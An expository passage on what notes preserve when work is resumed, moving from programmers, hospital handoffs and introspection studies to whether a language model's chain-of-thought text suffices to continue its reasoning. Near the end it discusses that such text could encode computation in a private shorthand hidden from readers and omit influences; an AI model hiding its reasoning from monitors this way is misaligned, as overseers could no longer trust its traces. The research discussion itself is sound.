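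Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, shows the limit of what she can recover by looking. Write *t* for the traces she finds, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ for two reasons she might have had. Then

$$\frac{P(r_1 \mid t)}{P(r_2 \mid t)} = \frac{P(t \mid r_1)}{P(t \mid r_2)} \times \frac{P(r_1)}{P(r_2)}.$$

If both reasons would have left the same traces, the first fraction on the right equals 1, and looking at the traces doesn't change her guess about which reason she had.

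Suppose a programmer returns to a line of code that she disabled earlier. Four times out of five she disables a line because it is slow, and otherwise because it sometimes crashes the program. The disabled line looks the same in both cases. If she always assumes the line was slow, she will be right 80% of the time but wrong every time the line was causing crashes.

She may not find out for months that she is mistaken about why the old line was switched off. Whether it was slow or crashed on empty orders, it needs replacing, so she writes the same replacement she would have written without the interruption. Her mistake first affects what she does when the company buys faster computers and she switches the old line back on because speed no longer matters. A note reading "crashes on empty orders" would have prevented this. A note reading "slow" would usually have been redundant, since she was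 going to assume that anyway.

People can rebuild the wrong goal in the same way. An editor who returns to a chapter and finds the first half shorter than it used to be may go on to shorten the second half. If she had actually been removing every mention of a person who had threatened to sue, she might leave his name in the second half.

### Notes against automatic histories

A note can record what the surroundings don't show. *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (DeLine and Parnin, 2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes in several media. Programmers seem to prefer informal notes. Parnin and Rugaber report that in one month of 2008, more than 11,000 users of the programming environment Eclipse opened its task list, but only 22 used it to create a subtask.

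DeLine and Parnin then ran a laboratory study in which 15 developers resumed interrupted programming tasks. They compared notes alone with two kinds of history that the software compiled automatically. One summarised the developer's activity as a list of program symbols, the names of parts of the code. The other showed snippets of code in the order the developer had worked on them. With either history, developers completed their tasks at about twice the rate of those who had only notes.

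With 15 people, that is weak evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers completed eight of ten tasks with a history and four of ten with notes. Even if the histories made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in six. The developers also strongly preferred the snippets, but the two histories differed in both order and content, so we can't tell which they liked, the order or the content.

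Parnin (2014), in *Supporting interrupted programming tasks with memory-based aids*, found effects of similar size with tools designed around the strengths and weaknesses of human memory. In one experiment, developers using these tools recalled nearly twice as many events from their past programming as they did with ordinary tools. In another, they remembered to carry out nearly twice as many of their intended actions.

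DeLine and Parnin concluded that notes restored goals well and context poorly. One likely reason is that the writer has to decide what to record before she knows what she will forget. Software that logs every edit removes the need to choose, so it keeps file names and other details that nobody would bother to write down. But a log of 14 edits to a billing file would not show whether the programmer was satisfied with the last one or about to undo it.

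The result does not show that histories help people continue as they would have without the interruption, because a developer who studied the history, disliked her old plan and finished the task another way would also count as a success.

Reviewing earlier research, Parnin and Rugaber (2012) wrote in *Programmer Information Needs after Memory Failure* that programmers' notes are often incomplete, and that this can cause attempts to resume a task to fail. Notes can also go unread, since nothing makes programmers return to the "TODO" comments they often leave in their code. Some programmers deliberately introduce an error that stops the program from building until they deal with it. This works as a reminder, but it also prevents them from working on anything else in the same code.

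Writing a note about a task may weaken the writer's memory of its context. In their study of programming sessions, Parnin and Rugaber describe earlier findings that written notes helped people recall a task but left them with less contextual detail than mental notes did. Perhaps people stop trying to remember the circumstances of a task once they think they have it on paper.

### Plans, handovers and end-of-day notes

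Writing notes also seems to help. Leroy and Glomb (2018), in *Tasks Interrupted*, studied people who had to leave a task unfinished and expected to be short of time when they returned. They kept thinking about the unfinished task and did worse on the interrupting task. They did better on it if they first wrote a brief "ready-to-resume" plan, noting where they were and what they would do when they came back. This benefit came before anyone had used the plan to resume, so it shows that writing a plan can free a person's attention, but not that the plan contains enough to continue from.

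Hospitals provide evidence about notes that someone else has to use. When doctors change shifts, the departing doctor hands over each patient to a colleague, usually in writing and in conversation. Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested a handoff scheme called I-PASS with trainee doctors at nine children's hospitals and departments. The name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients fell by 30%.

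Two parts of the scheme address gaps in ordinary notes. The first is contingency plans, which cover events that might happen after the handover. "Give the antibiotic at ten" is enough if the night goes as expected, but the next doctor may also need "if the fever returns, take blood first." The second is the synthesis, in which the receiving doctor restates the handover in their own words so that the departing doctor can correct any misunderstanding. A person who writes a note to herself has no such check, because by the time she finds a gap she may have forgotten what belonged in it.

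The fall in errors cannot be credited to the written part alone. Starmer and colleagues compared the hospitals before and after the change, and the programme also included training and feedback on how doctors conducted handovers.

Some programmers have developed similar habits on their own. For *Theory of Developer Momentum*, Starr, Mann and Storey (2026) interviewed 12 professional developers, ten of whom described using notes to keep work going across breaks, meetings or days. One reserves time at the end of the day to write notes and compared them to a prompt, "not to an LLM, but to myself". Another keeps a separate section of notes for whoever will take over the work.

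Even so, several developers said they had to rebuild their understanding at the start of each session. One said a mental picture of the code never lasted overnight, after an evening with friends or a three-hour film. Another had found it easy to resume one morning, thanks to a failing test, expanded notes and some diagrams. But that developer also said no other task had come in between, so memory may have helped too.

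The developers disagreed about the best place to stop. Some like to leave the code working, but one prefers to leave it broken, with a failing test and a few to-do notes, because a "purposefully jagged place" makes the work easier to resume. Others try to stop when they know the next step, since an unsolved problem is hard to restart. In each case, the developer arranges the surroundings as well as writing a note, so that they can see on the screen what to do the next day.

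When Starr and colleagues interviewed eight of the developers again in 2026, many were using AI agents to write code. One still relied on notes, and also had to write down more background for the agents to work from. In the earlier interviews, another developer had described asking an AI system to explain code they had just written, to help them remember it. The system could explain what the code does, but it would have to guess at any reasons the developer never wrote down.

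These interviews are evidence about what developers believe helps them. Starr and colleagues did not watch any of the 12 developers resume a task. They chose these developers because all 12 had talked in an earlier study about keeping work going.

### What notes keep and lose

Suppose a programmer is trying to find out why some customers receive the same invoice twice. At six o'clock she writes "Duplicate invoices. Tomorrow: check the retry setting" and goes home. The table compares what she knew that evening with what she can learn from the note and her surroundings the next morning.

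| Part of her state | That evening | In the note? | Can she rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stop the program sending invoices twice | Yes, in short form | Probably, from the customers' complaints |
| Next step | Check the retry setting | Yes | Perhaps, from the files she left open |
| Location | The setting is in the payments file | No | Yes, by searching |
| Rejected options | The database is not the cause | No | Only by testing it again |
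| Reasons | The duplicates all followed slow connections | No | Only if she notices the pattern again |

The note preserves the goal and the next step, both of which fit into a few words and are on the writer's mind when she stops. This is what one would expect from the developers' own accounts and from DeLine and Parnin's conclusion about goals.

She can easily leave a location out of her notes because it is on the screen while she writes. In their 2012 review, Parnin and Rugaber report that interrupted programmers often remember what a block of code does but not its name or where it is, and can spend a long time looking for it. Software can record locations with almost no effort, which may account for much of the advantage of automatic histories. She can usually recover a missing location from her surroundings, so leaving it out slows her down but seldom changes her decision.

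A rejected option may leave no trace in the code. One developer whom Starr and colleagues interviewed described following an approach as far as it would go, then throwing it out because it was no good. If the programmer with the duplicate invoices forgets that she ruled out the database, she may spend another morning testing it. A history of earlier versions would help if she had saved the failed attempt and thought to look. Parnin and Rugaber found that programmers consulted such a history before their first edit in only 4% of sessions, though their recordings missed anyone who used a separate program for this.

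If the retry setting turns out to be wrong, she corrects it, the duplicates stop, and the missing reason does no harm. But if the setting is correct, she has to decide where to look next. If she remembers that the duplicates followed slow connections, she will check what the program does when a connection times out. Otherwise, she knows only that yesterday's idea failed, and she may see no reason to look there before the database.

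People can lose track of where an idea came from in the same way. Parnin and Rugaber give the example of a programmer who knows she copied code from the web but can't recall the page. If the code later fails, she can't go back to see what its author had warned about.

There is little direct evidence on how often people's notes include rejected options or reasons. Counting completed tasks doesn't show this, because people can finish a task without either. A better experiment would ask people for their reasons when they are interrupted and again the next day, with and without their notes. It would then change something in the task and test whether they make the same choice they would have made before. The results would still be hard to interpret, because stating a reason to an experimenter rehearses it.

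## What a reasoner knows or does but cannot write down

The programmer chasing duplicate invoices lost her reasons overnight because she hadn't written them down. A longer note would have saved them, but that works only if the writer can put the missing part into words. Sometimes people can't, either because they have a skill they can't describe or because they don't know what influenced them.

### Otto's notebook

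*The Extended Mind*, a 1998 philosophy paper by Clark and Chalmers, makes the strongest claim for notes. It argues that in the right circumstances, a note can be part of a person's belief as well as a record of it.

They imagine two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum, reads that it is on 53rd Street, and walks there too. The argument runs as follows:

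1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. The belief was in her memory, ready for use.
2. Stored information counts as a belief because of the part it plays in guiding what a person thinks and does.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook plays the same part for him as the memory does for Inga.
4. It doesn't matter in itself that her memory is inside the skull and his entry is outside. Anyone who thinks it matters must point to some deeper difference.
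5. Otto therefore also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers add a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, so he walks there. Since only their notebooks differ, Clark and Chalmers conclude that what is written in them makes the two men's beliefs different.

Clark and Chalmers consider three features crucial to whether the notebook's contents count as Otto's beliefs: he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, and he automatically accepts what he reads. They are unsure whether a belief also requires a fourth, that Otto consciously accepted the information at some time in the past. Many working notes would lack at least one of the first three features. For example, an editor who reads "para 3, end" and wonders whether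 she still agrees has not accepted it automatically.

Clark and Chalmers regard the obvious differences between Otto and Inga as shallow. Someone could take Otto's notebook, but Inga could also lose access to her memory, for example by drinking too much. Otto can't read his notebook in the dark, but Inga can't consult her memory while she is asleep, and people still say she has beliefs then. Otto has to look at a page, but the cyborg in the film *The Terminator* is still remembering when he sees his memories displayed in front of him.

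In "Defending the Bounds of Cognition", a chapter in Menary's (2010) collection *The Extended Mind*, which has the same title as the paper, Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa accuse Clark and Chalmers of confusing being connected to a mind with being part of one. A mathematician may need a pencil to do a sum, they argue, but the pencil isn't thinking. Clark replies that no single neuron thinks either, so the question is whether Otto and his notebook form a system that does. Adams and Aizawa also argue that thoughts have meaning in their own right, while ink marks have it only because people agree on how to read them. Clark replies that when someone reasons by picturing the overlapping circles of a Venn diagram, the picturing is surely part of thinking, even though the circles stand for sets only by convention.

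Robert Rupert objected in 2004 that notebooks don't behave like human memory. When people learn to pair a word with a new partner, the old pairing interferes, but Otto can write down a friend's new address as easily as he wrote the old one. Rupert thought it simpler to say that minds stay in the head and make heavy use of tools. Clark replied that the notebook needs to resemble memory only in how it guides action. If Martians had memories free of interference, we would still say they remembered things.

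How much a note can carry doesn't depend on whether Otto's entry is part of his mind or something he reads on the way out. Both sides can agree that changing the entry from 53rd to 51st Street changes where he walks. On either view, the entry preserves the address from the day he wrote it to the day he needs it. Rupert's point even counts in favour of notes, since newer entries don't crowd out older ones the way newer goals do in memory.

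### From a stored fact to a half-finished thought

An address is among the easiest things to write down. Otto had finished learning the museum's address when he wrote it in his notebook, and a stranger who found the notebook could use it to walk there.

Clark and Chalmers also apply their view to thinking in progress, such as doing long multiplication on paper, rearranging Scrabble tiles to find a word, or developing philosophical ideas by writing. Players of the computer game Tetris can turn a falling shape with a button in about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, whereas turning it in their heads takes about 1,000. They often use the button to find out whether the shape will fit. But in all these examples the person is still working with the paper, tiles or screen, so the examples don't show that she could later recover her thought from what she left behind.

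In some tasks she could. Suppose someone multiplying 45 by 17 on paper stops after working out that 7 times 45 is 315. Anyone who knows the method can see that the next step is to work out 10 times 45 and add it, because the method determines the next step, as the rules did for Turing's clerk. A philosopher's half-written page determines much less about what comes next. She may have stopped because her second premise had begun to seem wrong, though she couldn't yet say why, and the page would look the same if she had only taken a break.

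Otto can safely accept what his notes say automatically, but doing the same could mislead someone in the middle of a problem, because she has ideas she hasn't accepted yet. If she only suspects that premise 2 is false but writes "premise 2 is false", and later trusts the note as Otto trusts an address, she will end up convinced of it. She would also have to write down how sure she was.

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) describes an experiment by Wilson (1974) that comes close to testing whether a written rule is a sufficient note. People learned a concept from examples, wrote down the rule they were using, and sorted a set of test items. A week later, they sorted the items again using their written rules, and strangers who had not learned the concept sorted them using the same rules. The learners' new sorts agreed more closely with the strangers' sorts than with their own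 earlier ones. The learners had evidently known something in the first week that they didn't put in the rule and couldn't recover from it. All the sorts agreed fairly well, so the loss was small, and the rules averaged only about eight words.

In a follow-up experiment, rules that people wrote at the start, or once they had mastered the concept, led to almost identical sorts. Rules from the middle of learning, when their thoughts were half-finished, did worse, even though they were longer. Wilson thought that people at that stage had hypotheses too complex to put into words easily. Ericsson and Simon suggest that people may have left things out because they were asked only for a rule, or that the test items may have reminded them of earlier examples they couldn't recall while writing. Asking for more detail might have fixed the first problem but not the second.

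### Skills that resist description

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that "we can know more than we can tell". He called such knowledge tacit. People can pick out a familiar face in a crowd, for example, without being able to say how they recognise it.

Another of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, which stops the fall. In a steady turn, the radius that balances the lean is approximately

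$$r = \frac{v^2}{g\,\tan\theta},$$

where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *θ* is the angle of lean. For a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 10 metres at 3 metres per second and about 42 metres at twice that speed. Few cyclists know this formula, and a beginner who memorises it will still fall off.

An engineer, however, could use the formula to design a bicycle that steers itself. At least part of the skill can be described, but a beginner can't turn the description into movements without practice.

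Ericsson and Simon argue that experts in particular find their skills hard to describe because people stop attending to the intermediate steps of a task as they practise it. This makes them faster but leaves them with only the result to report. A novice may therefore be able to describe steps that an expert no longer notices. Everybody has the same difficulty describing how they recognise a face, because people don't normally attend to the separate features that let them recognise it.

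Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the most important part of programming is not written down, even though the program is. He called this part the programmers' *theory* of the program, meaning their understanding of how it relates to the world, why each part is the way it is, and how to change it well.

His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had built it, and group B wanted to extend it for a slightly larger programming language. Group B had the full program text and extensive notes on the design, and could ask group A for advice. Even so, in several major cases group B proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. The compiler's structure already provided what group B needed, and the documentation discussed this at length. Group A spotted the problem immediately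 and suggested simple solutions within that structure.

The lasting damage came later, when other programmers took over the compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but they had added so much around it that it no longer served its purpose.

Naur concluded that nobody can rebuild the theory of a program from documentation alone. A good programmer sees that a new request resembles something the program already does, and Naur thought this was like seeing that two faces are alike, which no list of criteria can capture. He recommended that newcomers learn by working with people who already have the theory. If none are left, he thought it was usually better to discard the program and let a new team solve the problem from scratch.

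This is one case, reported without a comparison group. Group A may have been better at designing compilers, and other documentation might have served group B better. But adding information would not have been enough, because the notes already covered the relevant parts of the design and group B failed to see when they applied. A warning such as "use the existing table before adding a new one" could have prevented a particular mistake, if someone in group A had foreseen it. But sufficient notes would have had to explain how to handle every request that might come up over the next ten years.

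### Causes that people don't notice

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reversed Polanyi's phrase in the title of their paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They argued that people often explain their own decisions without any access to what caused them.

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone said no when asked whether it might have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson thought shoppers might habitually wait to choose until they have seen everything, which would favour the last item.

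If one of these shoppers had written down her reasons, she might have mentioned the knit or the weave. Her note could have been honest and still left out something that affected her choice.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which Nisbett and Wilson had chosen to bring a particular answer to mind later. For example, "ocean–moon" was meant to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the intended answers rose from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide".

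Some of the students may have been right about why they gave their answers. If 10% of students would have given the intended answer anyway, the word pairs made the difference for only about half of those who gave it. The experiment shows that the pairs influenced the group, but not which students were wrong.

Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people explain their choices by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a choice. Outsiders who only read a description of an experiment made much the same mistakes about its effects as the people who took part. Under this theory, people can still be right when the real cause is also a plausible one.

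They admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also say their studies don't prove that people could never report their thinking accurately.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that studies like the stocking study confuse a decision process with its causes. On this view, a shopper may know that she decided by comparing the weave, even if she doesn't know why the last pair looked better to her. This is a fair defence of introspection, but her note is still incomplete because it omits the effect of position on her choice.

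Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when an individual gives reasons that couldn't be true. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked the person why they had chosen it.

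People noticed the switch straight away in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed, the figure was at most 26%. They were no better at noticing when the two faces looked very different. Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards ruled out that people had seen the switch but were afraid to mention it. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, tried a similar trick with jam and tea, and people detected no more than a third of the switches.

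People were just as confident, emotional and specific about the switched photographs as about the ones they had chosen. Some praised features that only the switched face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as her smile, even though the woman in the switched photograph looked solemn.

Because the two sets of explanations were so alike, Johansson and colleagues suggest that people may make up reasons for their real choices too. The results don't establish this, because people may have had genuine reasons, forgotten them within seconds, and found new ones in the photograph they were holding. If so, they were reconstructing their reasons as programmers do when they return to their code, but from the wrong photograph. A person who had written "blonde, nice smile" before the switch would have had a good chance of noticing it.

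### How much thinking aloud can capture

Ericsson and Simon replied that most of the studies Nisbett and Wilson relied on had asked people about their thinking too late or in the wrong way. In their account, short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four at a time. People who think aloud report these things as they come up, but people who are asked later have to retrieve them from long-term memory, and may guess instead if a plausible answer is easy to find. People couldn't have answered some of the studies' questions from memory at all, such as how they would have reacted to a story with a passage removed.

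What people say can match what they do very closely when researchers ask at the right time. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell (1963), in which people stated their rule on each trial and then placed the card. They put it where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

The two sides also disagree about a puzzle that Maier studied in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they typically solved the puzzle within 45 seconds by turning a cord into a pendulum. Slightly fewer than a third said the hint had helped. Ericsson and Simon point out that the only people who didn't remember the hint were those who said the solution came in a single step rather than several. Nisbett and Wilson stress that the people who were first shown a useless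 hint, a weight twirling on a cord, all credited that hint instead of the one that had worked. So remembering a hint is not enough to show that a person knows what it did.

Ericsson and Simon expect people who think aloud to report everything in short-term memory, but only under favourable conditions. People tend to fall silent when a task gets difficult, and a thought that leads straight to an action may be gone before they can say it. Their reports will also omit anything they never attended to. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who considered a transcript of someone thinking aloud fairly reliable "for what it positively contains", but not for what it omits.

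They therefore disagree less about the stockings than it might seem. If a shopper had thought aloud, she would have reported examining the weave. Ericsson and Simon's own model predicts that she would have said nothing about position unless she had also been thinking about where each pair lay on the table.

More recent evidence suggests that people know a good deal about choices they make deliberately. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, each described by nine features such as size and nearby traffic. Participants then said how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers compared these answers with the weights that best explained each person's choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies about homes, and 0.57 in a third about films.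 In a survey, 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

Morris and colleagues also paid outside observers to work out the weights from people's choices. The observers' average correlation was lower than people's own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their choices that others can't infer by watching. People were worse at identifying their overall method, such as whether they had relied on a single feature. Just over a third got it right for homes and just under half for films, compared with one in six by chance.

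These conditions were favourable because the features appeared in a table, the instructions told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the questions were about features that people would expect to matter. Morris and colleagues suggest testing next whether people can report the influence of subtle visual cues, which would be more like the position of a pair of stockings.

### What better notes could repair

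Suppose a wine buyer tastes twelve wines and orders the eighth. While tasting it, she thought of a customer who dislikes oak, but by evening she has forgotten this. She could have written the thought down at once or, if she was too busy tasting, said it aloud while a colleague took notes. Notes made at the time would also make it harder for her to come up with a different reason in the evening and sincerely believe it.

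Asking the buyer to justify each judgement may change the judgement. Ericsson and Simon describe a study in which clinical psychologists took two or three times as long to assess patients when they had to explain their assessments as when they worked in silence. The psychologists also seemed to weigh the evidence differently. It is safer to have the buyer say whatever she is thinking than to keep asking her why.

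Her palate is harder to write down. "Too sharp for so little fruit" may be enough for another experienced buyer, but a beginner would have to taste the wine, preferably alongside her. A sample bottle would help more than another page of description. Better notes can help a trained reader find the right comparison, but a beginner would still need the training.

If the buyer chose the eighth wine partly because the seventh was bad, she can't write this down as a reason, because she doesn't know it. Writing sooner or at greater length won't help. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position by offering identical stockings to many people, and even then they couldn't tell which shoppers it had swayed. Someone studying the buyer would have to serve her the same wines in different orders, much as researchers change a language model's prompt to find influences that its chain-of-thought omits.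 She can still write down the order in which she tasted the wines, whether or not she thinks it matters, so that someone who later learns about the effect can take it into account.

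## Why a model can resume from its own full text

The wine buyer can't put her whole state into her notes, because some of it lies in her palate and in influences she never noticed. But a language model halfway through a chain-of-thought works only from its weights and the text in its context, so that text may be all it needs to continue.

Levy and colleagues illustrate this by imagining a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, her memory resets to what it was when she walked in. In each interval she can read the board and add one word. To make progress, she has to write down results she will need later, perhaps in a shorthand that only she understands. She may also do several calculations in her head and write only the last result, so an onlooker would see only part of her work and might misread that part.

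Unlike Turing's clerk, who follows explicit rules, the person in the room can use anything she knew when she entered. That knowledge corresponds to a model's weights.

### The argument

For a model, the argument has three steps:

1. On each pass, the model computes its output from the text so far, using weights that stay the same.
2. Nothing else from earlier passes reaches the new one. The model computes its hidden activations afresh, and they come out as they did before.
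3. The text therefore carries the whole state of the reasoning from one pass to the next.

The model $\mathcal{M}$ receives only the text $S_k$ at each pass of the loop $S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$, so it makes no difference whether the next pass runs immediately or a year later. The writer's state *s* in the sufficiency equation is therefore the note *m* itself, and a reader with the writer's weights must continue as the writer would have.

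The full text is usually much longer than the shortest note the model could resume from. It contains every earlier state as a prefix, along with any false starts, as a chess scoresheet contains every earlier position.

### What the numbers leave out

Levy and colleagues show how little such a text may explain with a function that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems. Each number depends on all the earlier ones:

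$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\,C_{n-1-i}, \qquad C_0 = 1.$$

When the function is asked for the sixth number, it writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, one number per call. It calculates 42 by adding 1×14, 1×5, 2×2, 5×1 and 14×1. If someone stops it after 14, it needs only the original request and the five numbers on the list to resume, even though the list shows none of the multiplication.

A second function could subtract 10 from every number it reads, do the same sum, and add 10 before writing. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it would subtract 10 at the end to report 42. This list would work just as well for that function, but it would mislead a reader who didn't know about the shift. A third function could compute two numbers per call and write only the second. It would need three calls and would write the list 1, 5, 42.

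These functions reach the same answer through different computations. Levy and colleagues conclude that the text lets the computation continue without recording how it reached that point. They suggest that even a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" could be a private marker for something else. The shifted list proves only that such a code is possible. Levy and colleagues also argue that models may not stray far from ordinary English, because they learn from huge amounts of it and using words in their usual senses may be easiest.

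### Stored intermediate results

In practice, the software running a model keeps some intermediate results, as well as the text, from one pass to the next. When the model produces a token, a mechanism called attention draws on every earlier token. At each layer, the model turns each earlier token's activations into a *key*, which helps determine how much weight that token gets, and a *value*, the information it contributes. Recomputing the keys and values for every new token would be slow, so the software stores them in a *key-value cache*, or KV cache.

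Levy and colleagues answer that the model can recompute everything in the cache from the text, so the cache only saves it from repeating that work. In a shorter version of their paper, they change the whiteboard story to reflect this. Before each ten-second interval, the person now rereads the board from the beginning and tries to predict each word, which rebuilds the mental work that led to it.

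A model that rereads its own text recovers all its hidden activations, including any that amount to a plan, whereas replaying a chess scoresheet doesn't bring back the player's plan.

In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models with up to 4 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Each model wrote 30 tokens with a cache and 30 without, always choosing the most probable token. Each model's two outputs were identical. Working without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

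Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, got the opposite result. They ran three models on school mathematics problems for up to 128 tokens, and the outputs with and without a cache differed every time. The outputs differed because the cached and uncached calculations add numbers in different orders, and computers often store a model's numbers in 16 bits, where the order can change how the sum is rounded. In the format they used, 2048 + 1 rounds back to 2048, so adding 1 twice leaves 2048, while adding 1 + 1 first gives 2050. When Chodavarapu and Xu switched to 32-bit numbers, the differences almost vanished and no token changed.

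A cache can therefore preserve traces of the arithmetic used to compute it. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) examined 59 problems on which a small model's output depended on which of two 16-bit formats the computer used. In 47.5% of cases, giving the model a cache from the other format was enough to switch its next token to the one produced with that format.

This is a narrow exception to the claim that the activations come out exactly the same. The text, weights, hardware and order of operations determine the rounding errors, so repeating the same procedure reproduces them. The errors change a token only when two candidates are nearly tied. The two cache studies needn't conflict, since Qasim and colleagues compared much shorter outputs on different hardware.

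### The same odds, a different continuation

Levy and colleagues treat the model as a pure function, meaning one that always gives the same output for the same input. They admit that this isn't quite right, because the software usually picks tokens at random, so they count the random seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices, as part of the input.

Without the seed, the text fixes the probability of each continuation, which is all the sufficiency equation requires, but not which continuation the model will write. Suppose two runs from the same text have a 95% chance of choosing the same token at each step, given that they have agreed so far. The chance that they still agree after 200 tokens is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about one in 28,500. If a model resumes a proof and takes a different route from the one it would have taken, that alone doesn't show that the interruption lost anything,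 because two uninterrupted runs would also have differed.

Random choices from before the interruption are safe, because the chosen words are already in the text.

### Plans that never become words

Although the text determines the activations, an activation can affect a much later word without any word in between expressing it. This is possible because attention gives each new pass direct access to the activations at earlier tokens.

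Rhyme is a simple case. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model could complete the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, Lindsey and colleagues found activations that seemed to represent "rabbit". When they suppressed these activations, the model more often chose another rhyme, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words leading up to the rhyme changed too.

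Maar and colleagues looked for the same effect in 23 other models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the average difference in activations between lines with different rhymes, then added that difference at a single token near the end of the first line. This reliably changed the rhyme at the end of the second line. One model had followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they pushed it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

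Some of a model's plan for a rhyme shows up in the words before it. Maar and colleagues took second lines that the models had written, removed the last word from each, and had the models complete them without seeing the first line. All the models returned to the original rhyme more often than chance.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, doubt that most models commit to a rhyme at the line break. In the largest models of three families, they could read information about the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. But replacing those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models relied on the activations at the word to rhyme with, so they seem to look back at "fright" when they produce a rhyme for it. Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break, and the replacement redirected its rhyme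 63% of the time.

The studies also differ on how large a model must be to plan. Maar and colleagues report planning in models with 1 billion parameters. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), changing rhyme-related activations in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters altered the words before the rhyme more than random sampling did. This was not the case in models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters.

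A model can resume from its own text even when the text doesn't reveal its plan. In an ordinary run, the same text and weights produce the same activations, and so the same plan. The rhyme experiments separated the plan from the text only because researchers changed the activations directly. Suppose they suppress "rabbit" and stop the model after "His hunger was". If they paste the text into a fresh run without changing the activations, the model will recompute its leaning towards "rabbit". The half-written line is therefore a sufficient note for the unaltered model, though a person reading it can't tell which rhyme is coming.

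### Reasoning in vectors

The claim that only tokens pass from one step to the next fails for models that do some of their reasoning without words. The best-known method is Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. As Kshirsagar explains in *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a model normally reduces its last hidden activations, a long list of numbers or *vector*, to a single word. Coconut skips this and feeds the vector straight back in as the next input. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the loop as

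$$h_t = F_\theta\big(E(x),\, e_{1:t}\big)_{\text{last}}, \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t),$$

where $E(x)$ is the prompt in vector form, $e_{1:t}$ are the vectors fed back so far, $F_\theta$ is the model and $h_t$ is its last hidden vector. The function $g$ either leaves that vector alone or transforms it in a way the model has learned. After a set number of these steps, the model goes back to producing words.

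Later methods change what is fed back into the model. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) reports that SoftThinking feeds back a mixture of word vectors weighted by their probabilities. If the model assigns 60% to "add" and 40% to "multiply", a written trace records only the word it picks, while the mixture includes both.

A vector can also hold much more information than a word can. In *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) calculate that a token can hold about 15 bits and a hidden vector of 2,560 numbers can hold 40,960. By that count, a 1,000-token trace could hold at most about 15,000 bits, well under half the capacity of one vector.

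Models don't necessarily use this capacity. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, found that a small model trained only on final answers did no better with such vectors than with no reasoning steps. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reports that a Coconut model didn't need its vectors on one test of logical reasoning, although they encoded reasoning steps on arithmetic problems. Kshirsagar trained a model to choose chess moves this way, then replaced its vectors with random noise or with one fixed vector. The share of its moves that were legal stayed at 61%. Removing the vectors hurt performance slightly, but setting them to zero cut the share to 9%.

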